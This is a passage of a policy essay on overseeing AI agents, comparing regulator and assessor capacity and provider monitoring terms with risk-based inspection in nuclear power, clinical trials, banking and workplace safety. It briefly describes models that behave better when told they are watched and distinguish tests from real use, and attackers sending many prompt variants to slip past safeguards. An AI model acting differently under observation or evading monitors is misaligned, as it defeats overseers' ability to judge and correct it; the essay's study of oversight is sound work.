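Fining a bank $1 million for a wrong classification would be unfair when experts can't agree on the right one. The penalty should apply to false statements of fact, such as saying that an agent can't move money when it can. The bank would declare which tools each agent has, what it can spend and who approves its actions, and the regulator would work out the tier. These facts are also quicker to verify than a classification. An inspector could compare the declared tools with the model provider's logs without reading any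 conversations.

Incident reports need similar checks, because they feed into the next assessment. An operator may leave the agent's tier unchanged if it attributes a failure to human error, but would have to raise it if it blamed the agent. Both explanations are often partly true, as they seem to be in Kiro's case. A regulator should ask for the permissions and logs as well as the operator's conclusion.

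### Whether regulators can do the checking

European regulators have strong powers on paper. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the rules on high-risk AI, can inspect premises without warning, demand documents and, under certain conditions, examine source code. They can also re-examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, which is necessary to deter false declarations.

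Regulators may not have the staff to use these powers often. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units. Some of these units, such as "AI for Societal Good", have little to do with enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues compare this with METR, which had 30 employees working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 200 people to implement the AI Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit.

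Pay makes recruitment harder:

| Employer | Base salary for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |

The AI Office can't match AI companies' salaries, and it pays much less than even another public body. It is also unclear how the office will get the computing power it needs to test advanced models.

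National authorities face similar problems. Germany's draft law proposed 100 staff for its authority. If each of them checked 20 declarations a year, which is generous given their other duties, the authority could check 2,000. That would be more than one in five only if it supervised fewer than 10,000 agents. With 100,000 agents, it could check only 2%, and the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to deter a false declaration that saved $200,000.

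Regulators have some time to prepare, because in June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to the proposed delay in the duties on high-risk systems. The first of these duties will now apply from December 2027. But more staff alone won't be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional inspections are a poor way to oversee agents, whose behaviour can change between visits. Regulators would need some continuous information from operators, such as the daily refund totals suggested earlier, to decide when to visit.

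### Independent assessors

Independent assessors could do some of this work. METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control. Its recent reviews of Anthropic show how much the value of an outside assessment depends on the terms of the review.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only what the company has written can find weak arguments but will probably miss omitted facts. METR's November review of automated research had better terms. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal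 data and could redact only non-public information, and METR could say whether redactions had affected its findings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a further step, giving a METR team access like an employee's. METR will publish the results. This could address several causes of bad assessments, because evaluators inside the company can check permissions, notice changes and question a convenient risk score. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

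Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last point seems the most serious, because METR can't make Anthropic act on its findings or invite it back. METR's willingness to say that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold is still some evidence of independence.

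Companies can also give assessors less access than they promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give assessors access like an employee's. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but considers them short of that pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo, which tests AI models and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the company.

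That approach would also suit ordinary operators, few of which could host a permanent team. The bank could claim, for example, that its payment agent can't pay an unapproved account, and an assessor could spend a day trying to make it pay one. A law could let the regulator choose the assessor and require the bank to pay, so that an assessor who found problems wouldn't risk losing the bank's business.

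## How other industries match inspection to risk

Regulators have long matched inspection to risk in nuclear plants, clinical trials, banks and factories. Some regulators have decades of failure statistics, and researchers have tested several inspection methods in randomised experiments. The results mostly favour concentrating inspection on the worst risks. But these regulators know far more about what they inspect than anyone yet knows about AI agents.

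### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000 to replace a system with a reputation for inconsistent and subjective judgements. Every plant receives the same baseline inspections, and plants that perform badly receive additional ones.

At least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work at each nuclear plant and observe it daily. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects such as engineering and radiation protection. Plants also report performance indicators every quarter. One counts unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns. According to the NRC, more than three scrams over roughly a year of operation turn the indicator from Green to White, more than six turn it Yellow, and more than 25 turn it Red.

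According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the White threshold from experience, so that 95% of reactors were on the better side of it. The NRC based most of the higher thresholds on estimates of risk and left some blank because it couldn't tie the indicator to risk data. A regulator of AI agents could likewise start by flagging the worst 5% of refund agents before anyone knows how dangerous their failures are.

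Inspectors' findings get the same four colours. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) bases the colour on how much a deficiency increased the expected frequency of damage to the reactor's core:

| Colour | Added core-damage frequency, per reactor per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
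| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

The limits are ten times stricter for faults that could cause a large, early release of radiation.

The calculation accounts for how long the fault lasted. Suppose poor maintenance disables a backup pump, which raises the yearly chance of core damage by 60 in a million until the pump is repaired. If the plant repairs it after a month, the increase averaged over the year is 5 in a million, which is White. If nobody notices the fault for a year, the increase is the full 60 in a million, which is Yellow.

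These colours determine what happens next. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the responses in an "Action Matrix":

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | White results | Reviews the plant's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Also checks independently how far the problem extends |
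| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Inspects broadly, assesses the plant's safety culture and considers further action, up to a shutdown |

A fifth column covers unacceptable performance. The matrix lets a plant's owner know in advance what a bad result will lead to. To depart from it, NRC managers need approval from the head of the agency's staff, who must inform the commissioners.

In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure, rather than aim for an average number as before. Staff then reviewed 25 years of results. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed cutting baseline inspection by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year per site to 1,245. Reactor safety would lose 30% of its hours, security 48% and emergency preparedness 56%.

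The commissioners approved most of this in March 2026, with two changes set out in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Staff had wanted to replace inspections averaging 280 hours a year with a 175-hour engineering inspection every year. The commissioners made it every three years, an average of 58 hours a year. They also kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which staff had wanted to abolish as a routine inspection. Two people will now carry it out every three years, an average of 35 hours a year, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. These two changes would bring the total down to roughly 1,160 hours, a cut of about 42%, although NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives 38%.

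The case for the cuts is that performance has improved. The annual number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that could have led towards core damage) fell by about 60% over 25 years. Rapid reactor shutdowns, or scrams, have averaged about half their level in the programme's first five years since 2020, despite a slight recent rise. Findings worse than Green have been about 70% less frequent since 2015 than before.

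Findings alone are weak evidence, because inspectors who look less find less. Green findings dropped to a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections. The improvement is probably real, because the NRC staff recognised this problem and relied more on scrams and precursors, and because inspection hours had fallen by only about 7% since 2000. But it happened under roughly 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so it can't show what will happen under 1,200. Hampton's figures on alcohol measures had the same weakness.

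The staff admitted they could not calculate the right number of hours from these trends. They also warned that smaller teams might miss hidden design faults and that inspectors might take longer to spot declining performance. Congress and the president had directed the agency to reduce burdens, so the statistics were not the only reason for the cuts. One commissioner voted for the changes but warned that "the devil will be in the details", according to the NRC. The agency plans a broad assessment by December 2028 and can increase inspection again if safety declines significantly.

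In the review, inspections of how plants find and fix problems produced 972 findings over ten years. Twelve were serious enough to be rated White, and none of those came from the large team inspection held every two years. Resident inspectors, who were at the plant regularly, and inspectors who followed up a particular problem were more likely to find the serious deficiencies. This is some evidence for Gardhouse and colleagues' view that occasional inspections are a poor way to oversee agents.

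The bank could adapt the colour bands by using expected loss instead of core damage. Suppose its payee-checking software breaks and the payment agent's failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% for 200 payments. At $50,000 per failure, the added expected loss is $10,000. If a similar fault doubled the refund agent's failure rate from 0.5% to 1% for 200 refunds, the added expected loss would be only $200. The bank could respond to the first fault with a full investigation and to the second with a routine repair. But it would need good estimates of failure rates. The NRC gets its estimates from detailed models of how each plant's equipment can fail, and no comparable models exist for agents.

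Under another NRC memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 26 January, a White finding no longer moves a plant to a higher column of the matrix if the plant itself identified the problem. The NRC still checks that the plant has dealt with it. The change gives owners a reason to look for faults themselves. A similar rule could encourage operators to find out what their agents have done, even if they would rather not know.

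The same memorandum also stopped several White results from adding up to Column 3. That rule would be riskier for agents. If 30 of a bank's agents each had a minor failure because they ran on the same faulty model, the shared cause could be much more serious than any single failure. The NRC partly addresses this risk by expecting a plant with several White results in one area of safety to look for a common cause.

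The agency is also giving up control of the mock attacks that test plants' security. By 2028 the plants' owners will run these drills while NRC staff observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A bank regulator could similarly observe while a bank inserts fake errors into its own review queue. This would save the regulator work, but the bank would choose how hard to make the test.

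### Clinical trials

The sponsor of a clinical trial, the company or university that runs it, has to check that hospitals protect patients and record results accurately. Traditionally, monitors travelled to each hospital and compared the trial's data with patients' medical records, often entry by entry.

The international standard for running trials, ICH E6(R3), favours a more selective approach. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, adopted it in January 2025. Sponsors identify the data and procedures that matter most to patients' safety and to the reliability of the results, then monitor in proportion to the risks. They can combine visits with centralised monitoring, in which staff look for odd patterns in the data from every hospital. If one hospital's patients never reported any side effects, for example, the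 sponsor might send someone to find out why.

Researchers have tested this approach more rigorously than almost any other form of risk-based monitoring. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu et al., 2017) reports the results of the German ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive monitoring (104 sites) or monitoring adapted to each trial's risks (109 sites). Independent auditors then counted the patients with at least one major violation of good practice.

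The two groups did about equally well. The researchers had set a limit beforehand on how much worse risk-adapted monitoring could acceptably do, and the result stayed within it. Extensive monitoring could have reduced the frequency of major findings by at most 8.2%. Risk-adapted monitoring used less than half the resources.

The French study OPTIMON had a similar design. Its researchers rated the risk of each clinical study and randomly assigned the participating sites to either intensive monitoring or monitoring based on that rating. They checked for serious errors that remained in patients' consent and eligibility, the reporting of serious side effects, and the main outcome. The result was too imprecise to settle the question by itself.

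Klatte and colleagues (2021) combined the two studies in *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The risk of a major or critical finding under risk-based monitoring was 1.03 times the risk under extensive monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The reviewers had moderate confidence that risk-based monitoring was no worse. Extensive monitoring used up to 3.4 times as many resources, but they had low confidence in that figure.

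At the top of that interval, serious errors would rise by a third. If less monitoring increased both agents' failures by the same proportion, the expected loss would rise by 33 cents per refund and about $16.50 per payment, on the earlier figures. The clinical evidence is therefore a good reason to try lighter monitoring of refunds, but a weak one for payments.

Another study in the review tested whether visits help when a sponsor already analyses the data centrally. All the sites had central monitoring and checks by their own staff, and a random half also received annual visits. Monitors found major or critical problems for 6.4% of participants at the sites with visits and 3.8% at the others. The visits probably caught some problems that the other methods missed, and they cost about $2 million. A bank that relied only on automated log analysis would probably miss some problems too, such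 as a supplier's complaint that nobody had entered into the system.

Brosteanu and colleagues also concluded that checking a sample of patients seemed enough to find systematic problems. Violations clustered in particular trials, which suggests that overcomplicated or badly justified rules caused many of them. Monitoring can't fix a badly designed trial. Similarly, if the bank's refund policy is ambiguous, reviewers will keep finding the same mistakes until the bank rewrites it.

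### Banking

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and detect fraud. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on these models. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent people validate them, and review each model at least once a year. They also introduced "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough influence to get it changed.

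In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge but lets the timing of validation vary from model to model. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

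How closely a bank oversees a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business, which can be measured by the size of the loan portfolio concerned, for example. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps manage financial risk or meet a legal requirement generally counts as riskier. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, follow its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

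The guidance also covers inherent risk, which comes from a model's complexity, assumptions and data. A simple model, like the bank's payment agent with its fixed workflow, can still need close oversight because a lot depends on it. The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess their models' combined risk too, since several models may rely on the same data or assumptions. This precaution would catch 30 agents sharing one faulty model.

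None of this formally applies to the bank's agents. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The exclusion is understandable, but it means that an agent able to send the bank's money to outside parties lacks the detailed federal guidance that covers even a simple credit-scoring formula.

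The gap may be temporary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June they were questioning banks about it but not telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

Some of the guidance would be hard to apply to agents anyway. Banks validate a model partly through outcomes analysis, which compares its estimates with what happened. If a model gives a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank can wait and count the defaults. The payment agent doesn't produce an estimate, and the bank may never learn that a meeting summary left out an important point. The refund agent is an intermediate case, because an investigator can find out whether a claim was false, but this takes time.

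In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, proposed 12 sound practices for AI. They cover governance, the stages of an AI system's life, cyber risk and outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards against risks from AI, including agents.

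Four of the 12 practices concern governance across the whole organisation. They give the board and senior management a central role and inform whether to adopt an AI technology and at what scale, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). A bank's board can still decide not to give an agent access to payments, whereas an NRC inspector arrives after a plant exists.

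The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) proposals as an acknowledgement that people can't review everything agents do at scale. The studies of tired reviewers support this. The FSB published its final report in October, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The FSB has no legal power over banks, so the practices it proposes will matter only as far as national regulators and banks adopt them.

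The evidence for the banking approach is weaker than for the other regimes. US regulators justify the new guidance with supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, which outsiders can't check as easily as they can count scrams. A bank could reasonably borrow the inventory, effective challenge and materiality from this guidance, but nobody has tested their effects the way ADAMON tested monitoring in clinical trials.

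### Workplace and environmental inspection

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually go to workplaces where people have been getting hurt, so a simple comparison can make it look as if inspections cause injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* by studying inspections that California's workplace safety regulator had chosen at random within high-hazard industries. They compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

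Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or the firms' survival. This is good evidence that inspections can prevent harm. But the inspectors' agency could issue fines, so an assessor with no power over the bank might achieve less.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines whether OSHA, the federal safety regulator, was inspecting the right workplaces. The researchers studied a programme that had assigned some inspections at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if OSHA had chosen different workplaces.

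Researchers compared two ways OSHA could have chosen which workplaces to inspect. It could have picked those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, or simply those where it expected the most injuries. The first method would have prevented more than twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices, and the second nearly as many as the first. Either would have been worth up to $850 million to society over the decade they examined.

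This is encouraging for matching monitoring to risk, because the benefit of monitoring is harder to estimate than the risk, and in this case a regulator that knew only the risk would have lost little. The same may not be true of agents, because an inspection of an agent may be out of date after the next model update, whereas a factory inspection can lead to a guard on a dangerous machine that protects workers for years.

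A study in the Indian state of Gujarat had less encouraging results. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator also had to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants complied only slightly better with pollution limits.

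The researchers think that poor targeting explains this. The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose itself. The regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and better information would have reduced emissions further.

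Random inspections in California may have worked better than the extra inspections in Gujarat because the California regulator chose sites from high-hazard industries, so the inspections were already partly targeted. The extra inspections in Gujarat often went to plants with less to find.

The Gujarat results are a fair objection to spending most of a monitoring budget on random checks. If the bank took half its reviewers off flagged refunds and had them read refunds at random, it would probably catch fewer mistakes. A small random sample is still worthwhile because it can show whether the bank has ranked its agents correctly. Similarly, without OSHA's random inspections, researchers would have struggled to work out that OSHA could have targeted its inspections better.

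### What agent monitoring lacks

Inspectors in these industries can rely on several things that people monitoring agents lack, and the most important is probably failure statistics. Emergency reactor shutdowns and serious injuries are fairly easy to recognise and count, and the law requires companies to report them. Agent operators have no common definition of a failure. One bank might count only refunds that lost money, while another counts every refund that broke its policy.

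Statistics on agents' common failures could accumulate very quickly. Few reactors have as many as four unplanned scrams in a year, so the NRC needs years of data to detect a trend. On the earlier figures, a bank that handled 10,000 refunds a week would see about 50 failures in the first week. Regulators could use these counts well if banks agreed on what to count. The counts wouldn't help much with rare disasters, for which the NRC depends on its models of how plants fail.

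Agents also change much faster than reactors. The NRC's trends come from a fleet whose designs have stayed broadly the same for 25 years. The agency is careful about applying that experience to anything else, and is developing a separate oversight programme for advanced reactors that will determine whether they need resident inspectors. An agent on a new model is in some ways a new design. If the bank's provider replaced the model every three months, a clean record from the old model would be only weak evidence about the new one. The bank could run a fixed set of test cases after each update to see how much had changed, but these would catch only the kinds of failure it had thought to test for.

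There are also few trained inspectors for agents. The United States has more than 50 nuclear plants, so the NRC needs over 100 resident inspectors, nearly as many people as the EU's AI Office had in total in late 2025. Even the NRC has trouble filling these jobs, and it reported that seven of its resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025. Its inspectors also need new skills as they take over work from specialists, and the commissioners have ordered more training. Inspectors of agents would need to understand both AI and the business that uses it, since someone who knows language models but not banking may not recognise a suspicious invoice.

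Inspectors' legal access varies more. Under US rules, a nuclear plant must give resident inspectors the same access as its regular employees. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only because the company agreed to it, and the evaluators that the draft SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies have no legal basis yet. Examiners of US national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs, so they could probably demand its AI agents' logs today. They may find it harder to get records from the company that supplies the model.

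Experiments are easier to run in agent monitoring than in any of the four regimes. OSHA's researchers had to wait five years to count injuries. A regulator that supervised 400 refund agents could randomly assign half to a monthly review and half to a quarterly one, then compare the two groups' losses after a year. It could also ask banks to replay the same complaints through an agent under different controls, which isn't possible with a reactor or a patient.

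## What operators are told about monitoring

A bank may not realise that its model provider reads what the bank's AI agents write, whereas a nuclear plant's owner can hardly miss the inspectors on its site. Providers publish information about their monitoring, but how much a bank can learn from it depends on which facts the provider includes and who at the bank sees them.

### The parts of a notice

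A notice can have up to seven parts. If a provider monitored the bank's refund agent, it might tell the bank the following:

| Part | What the provider might tell the bank |
|---|---|
| Existence | It monitors the bank's agents |
| Purpose | It is looking for fraud and cyberattacks |
| Data covered | It keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days |
| Methods | An AI system reads everything, and staff read what the system flags |
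| Timing | The AI system works continuously |
| Findings | On 3 March the refund agent approved 40 claims with identical wording |
| Possible consequences | It may suspend the bank's account |

The provider can give six of these in advance, but it can share findings only after it has some. It can also give some parts and withhold others. For example, a regulator might tell the bank that it will test the payment agent this year without naming the date. That isn't covert monitoring, because the bank knows the test is coming.

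Notice must include at least the first three parts, but the others can matter just as much in practice. For example, a bank may be allowed to have software scan a discussion of a takeover but not to let an outsider read it, so it also needs to know the monitoring methods.

### Consent, publication and explanation

Giving notice is different from asking permission. A regulator can notify a bank of an inspection the bank would rather avoid. Even a signed acknowledgement may not amount to consent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) makes this point about employees, who can rarely refuse an employer freely, and treats their click on a monitoring notice as a record that they received the information. A large bank has more bargaining power with its provider than an employee has with an employer, but a small company that depends on one model may not.

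Publishing information about monitoring differs from notifying an operator. Anyone can read a public web page, including fraudsters, yet an operator such as a bank's payments team may never see it. A notice goes to a particular operator and can include facts that should stay private, such as an alert about one of its agents.

In AI, "transparency" often means explaining how a model reaches its outputs. Even if the bank knew everything about its provider's monitoring, it might not know why the refund agent approved a particular claim.

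### Operators, staff, users and the agent itself

A provider that notifies the bank has not notified the employees whose meetings appear in the transcripts or the customers whose complaints appear in the prompts. The provider usually has no contact with these people, so the bank has to decide what to tell them, subject to any legal duties.

Operators, auditors, users and affected outsiders may not all need the same information. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that operators need current warnings, while auditors need records of permissions and policies. Users need to know what the agent did and what they can still change. An affected outsider may need only the action that involved them, the organisation responsible and a way to get the action corrected. Shi and DiFranzo would draw all these accounts from one record to keep them consistent.

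They also examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only one clearly showed a way to challenge an action. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail and had one main coder, so the figures don't show how common appeals are in practice. The figures do suggest that people who learn about monitoring may still not learn how to dispute a finding.

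An agent that is told it is being monitored may behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the monitoring would be poor evidence of how it behaves unobserved. The size of this effect is hard to estimate for a given agent, but operators should take it seriously because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

The bank can tell its payments staff about a planned test without mentioning it in the agent's instructions. Keeping the test secret from every agent is harder, because the meeting agent would learn of it if managers discussed it in a meeting that the agent summarised. Models may also learn from published terms that providers monitor them. An operator can probably hide only specifics, such as the date of a test or which invoices are fake.

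### What model providers tell business customers

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclose that they monitor business customers for misuse. Microsoft uses algorithms to look for signs of abuse in how customers use the models it hosts, including OpenAI's. If the algorithms detect any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review, first by AI models and then by people if necessary. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days unless the law or a risk of harm requires it to keep them longer.

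Anthropic also deletes most data sent through its programming interface within 30 days. But if its classifiers flag content, it can keep that content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Anthropic could therefore still hold a record of a false alarm about the bank's refund agent long after the bank had deleted its own.

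The table shows the main terms as of late 2026.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | Automated detection, then AI review of a sample | Automated classifiers and abuse logs | Automated classifiers |
| Retention | No period on its main data page | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Usually 30 days; up to two years for flagged content |
| Human review | Flagged content or suspicious patterns | Limited or excluded under special arrangements; unclear for default logs | For the most capable models, only through controlled access, such as after a flag |
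| Exemptions | Approved customers only | Approved customers only | By agreement; restricted for the most capable models |

Microsoft and Anthropic give the most detail about human reviewers. Microsoft employees need a manager's approval to see flagged content, and reviewers must be located in the European Economic Area if the model is deployed there. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, commits the company to recording every access in a log that reviewers can't alter. OpenAI's description of its default logs doesn't cover when staff may read them.

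Exemptions are easy to misunderstand because they may not cover automated monitoring. "Zero data retention" means that the provider doesn't store the customer's content after processing a request, but it can still check the content as it arrives. Microsoft may run AI review even for customers whose storage and human review it has switched off. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's real-time classifiers also continue to cover all traffic.

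Not every operator can get an exemption. Microsoft offers one only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, which probably excludes many small companies. OpenAI lists its agents service as ineligible for zero data retention and keeps the data it needs to run an agent until the customer deletes it. A bank that had arranged zero retention for a chatbot would need to check the retention terms again before building an agent on that service.

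Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers that previously had none. Its reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and thought it could seriously hurt its business, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

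Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to accept. Anthropic then worked on an alternative with more than 100 of them and with a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the result. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse it and send alerts directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read it. Customers had explained that strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal advice, and that their own staff already had clearance.

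Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the models without retention, though Anthropic may change or withdraw that option.

OpenAI has developed a similar system. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promises customers full alerts and limits its own view to each alert's category and severity. Customers can share more if they want to appeal. Both systems give operators the findings about their own agents, probably the most useful part of a notice. If the bank learned that someone was using its agent with an employee's stolen login, it could act the same day.

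The bank could learn from all these documents that providers monitor its agents, broadly why, and in most cases how long they keep the data. It would also learn that the company hosting a model matters as much as the company that built it. If the bank used an OpenAI model through Microsoft, Microsoft would do the monitoring and would not pass the prompts to OpenAI. But Anthropic's retention rules apply to its most capable models even on other companies' clouds.

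The bank would not learn from the documents how often the classifiers mistake ordinary banking for abuse. It also could not work out whether anyone had read its transcripts, unless it qualified for the access logs that Anthropic offers some customers. Microsoft warns that severe or recurring abuse can lead to restricted access, and in an older version of its guidance it advised customers to be ready to respond to notices of suspected abuse. The bank would still struggle to predict what would get its refund agent suspended.

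Sometimes a provider acts on a finding without telling the customer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some of its safeguards were invisible to users. The company soon apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It said flagged requests would now visibly switch to an older model, and business customers using its API would receive a reason for any refusal. Without such notice, an operator would find it very hard to fix an agent that suddenly performs worse.

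### Telling employees about unapproved agents

Providers notify the customers they know about, but a company may be running agents its managers have never heard of. An employee can install a coding assistant or write a short script that calls a model. In a 2025 global survey that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of respondents had avoided revealing when they used AI at work.

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free tool that scans company Windows laptops every hour for AI agents. It looks for programs that connect to a known AI service and checks whether they also run commands on the computer. Watching for commands alone doesn't work well, because a script that downloads and installs ordinary software can behave exactly like an agent. The tool doesn't read prompts or file contents.

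Canale and Soulis tested the tool on one laptop with 12 simulated agents and nine ordinary programs. It found all 12 agents in most of five runs and never flagged an ordinary program. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour each wrongly flagged four of the nine ordinary programs. But Canale and Soulis had corrected the tool after earlier runs of the same test, and they scanned each agent seconds after it started. When they scanned at random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, they found it in 15 of 40 scans. An hourly scan could easily miss an agent that runs for a few minutes.

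When the tool finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the agents on the laptop, marks the approved ones and links to the company's AI policy. The employee must tick a box to close the window, which returns after every scan that still detects the agent. The tool records which version of the text the employee accepted, though Canale and Soulis admit that this doesn't prove anyone read it.

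The tool never blocks an agent, for three reasons. Blocking may push employees towards personal devices, where the company sees even less. Most employees mean well and may not know that a policy exists. Companies also already have other software that can block programs. Canale and Soulis contrast their approach with Microsoft's tool for discovering agents on laptops. According to that tool's guidance, "end users are not notified or affected".

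The reasons are plausible, but the test included no employees, so it can't show that people stop using unapproved agents once they see the notice. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that employees could also start dismissing the hourly window without reading it. The bank might sensibly notify an employee who uses an unapproved writing assistant, but it should block an unapproved agent that can reach the payment system.

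Agent Detector also has a silent mode, which lets a company count false alarms in a pilot group before anyone sees a window. Under French law, an employer must still tell employees about a monitoring device before it collects information about them, and companies with at least 50 employees must first consult their works council. A French company could therefore withhold individual findings during the pilot, but it would have to tell employees that the tool exists.

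### Hard cases

The only mention of monitoring might be a clause on page 43 of the bank's contract with its provider. If the clause covers what the provider watches and why, the bank has received notice, since a large bank's lawyers should read its contracts. That is a weaker argument for a five-person company that accepted standard terms online. Even at the bank, the manager responsible for the payment agent may not know about the monitoring, so the provider should also write to that manager.

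A provider can make a notice about monitoring much harder to miss by requiring the customer to act. For example, Anthropic's customers with zero data retention generally had to turn retention on before they could use its most capable models. Someone at each company therefore had to make that decision, but may not have told the rest of the company.

A statement such as "we may monitor use of our services" falls short of notice because it doesn't give the scope of the monitoring, only that it may exist. A bank couldn't tell from it whether its provider counts refunds or reads discussions of takeovers, so it couldn't decide which agents to run on the provider's service. The provider should at least describe the data it collects and why, though it wouldn't have to publish its detection thresholds.

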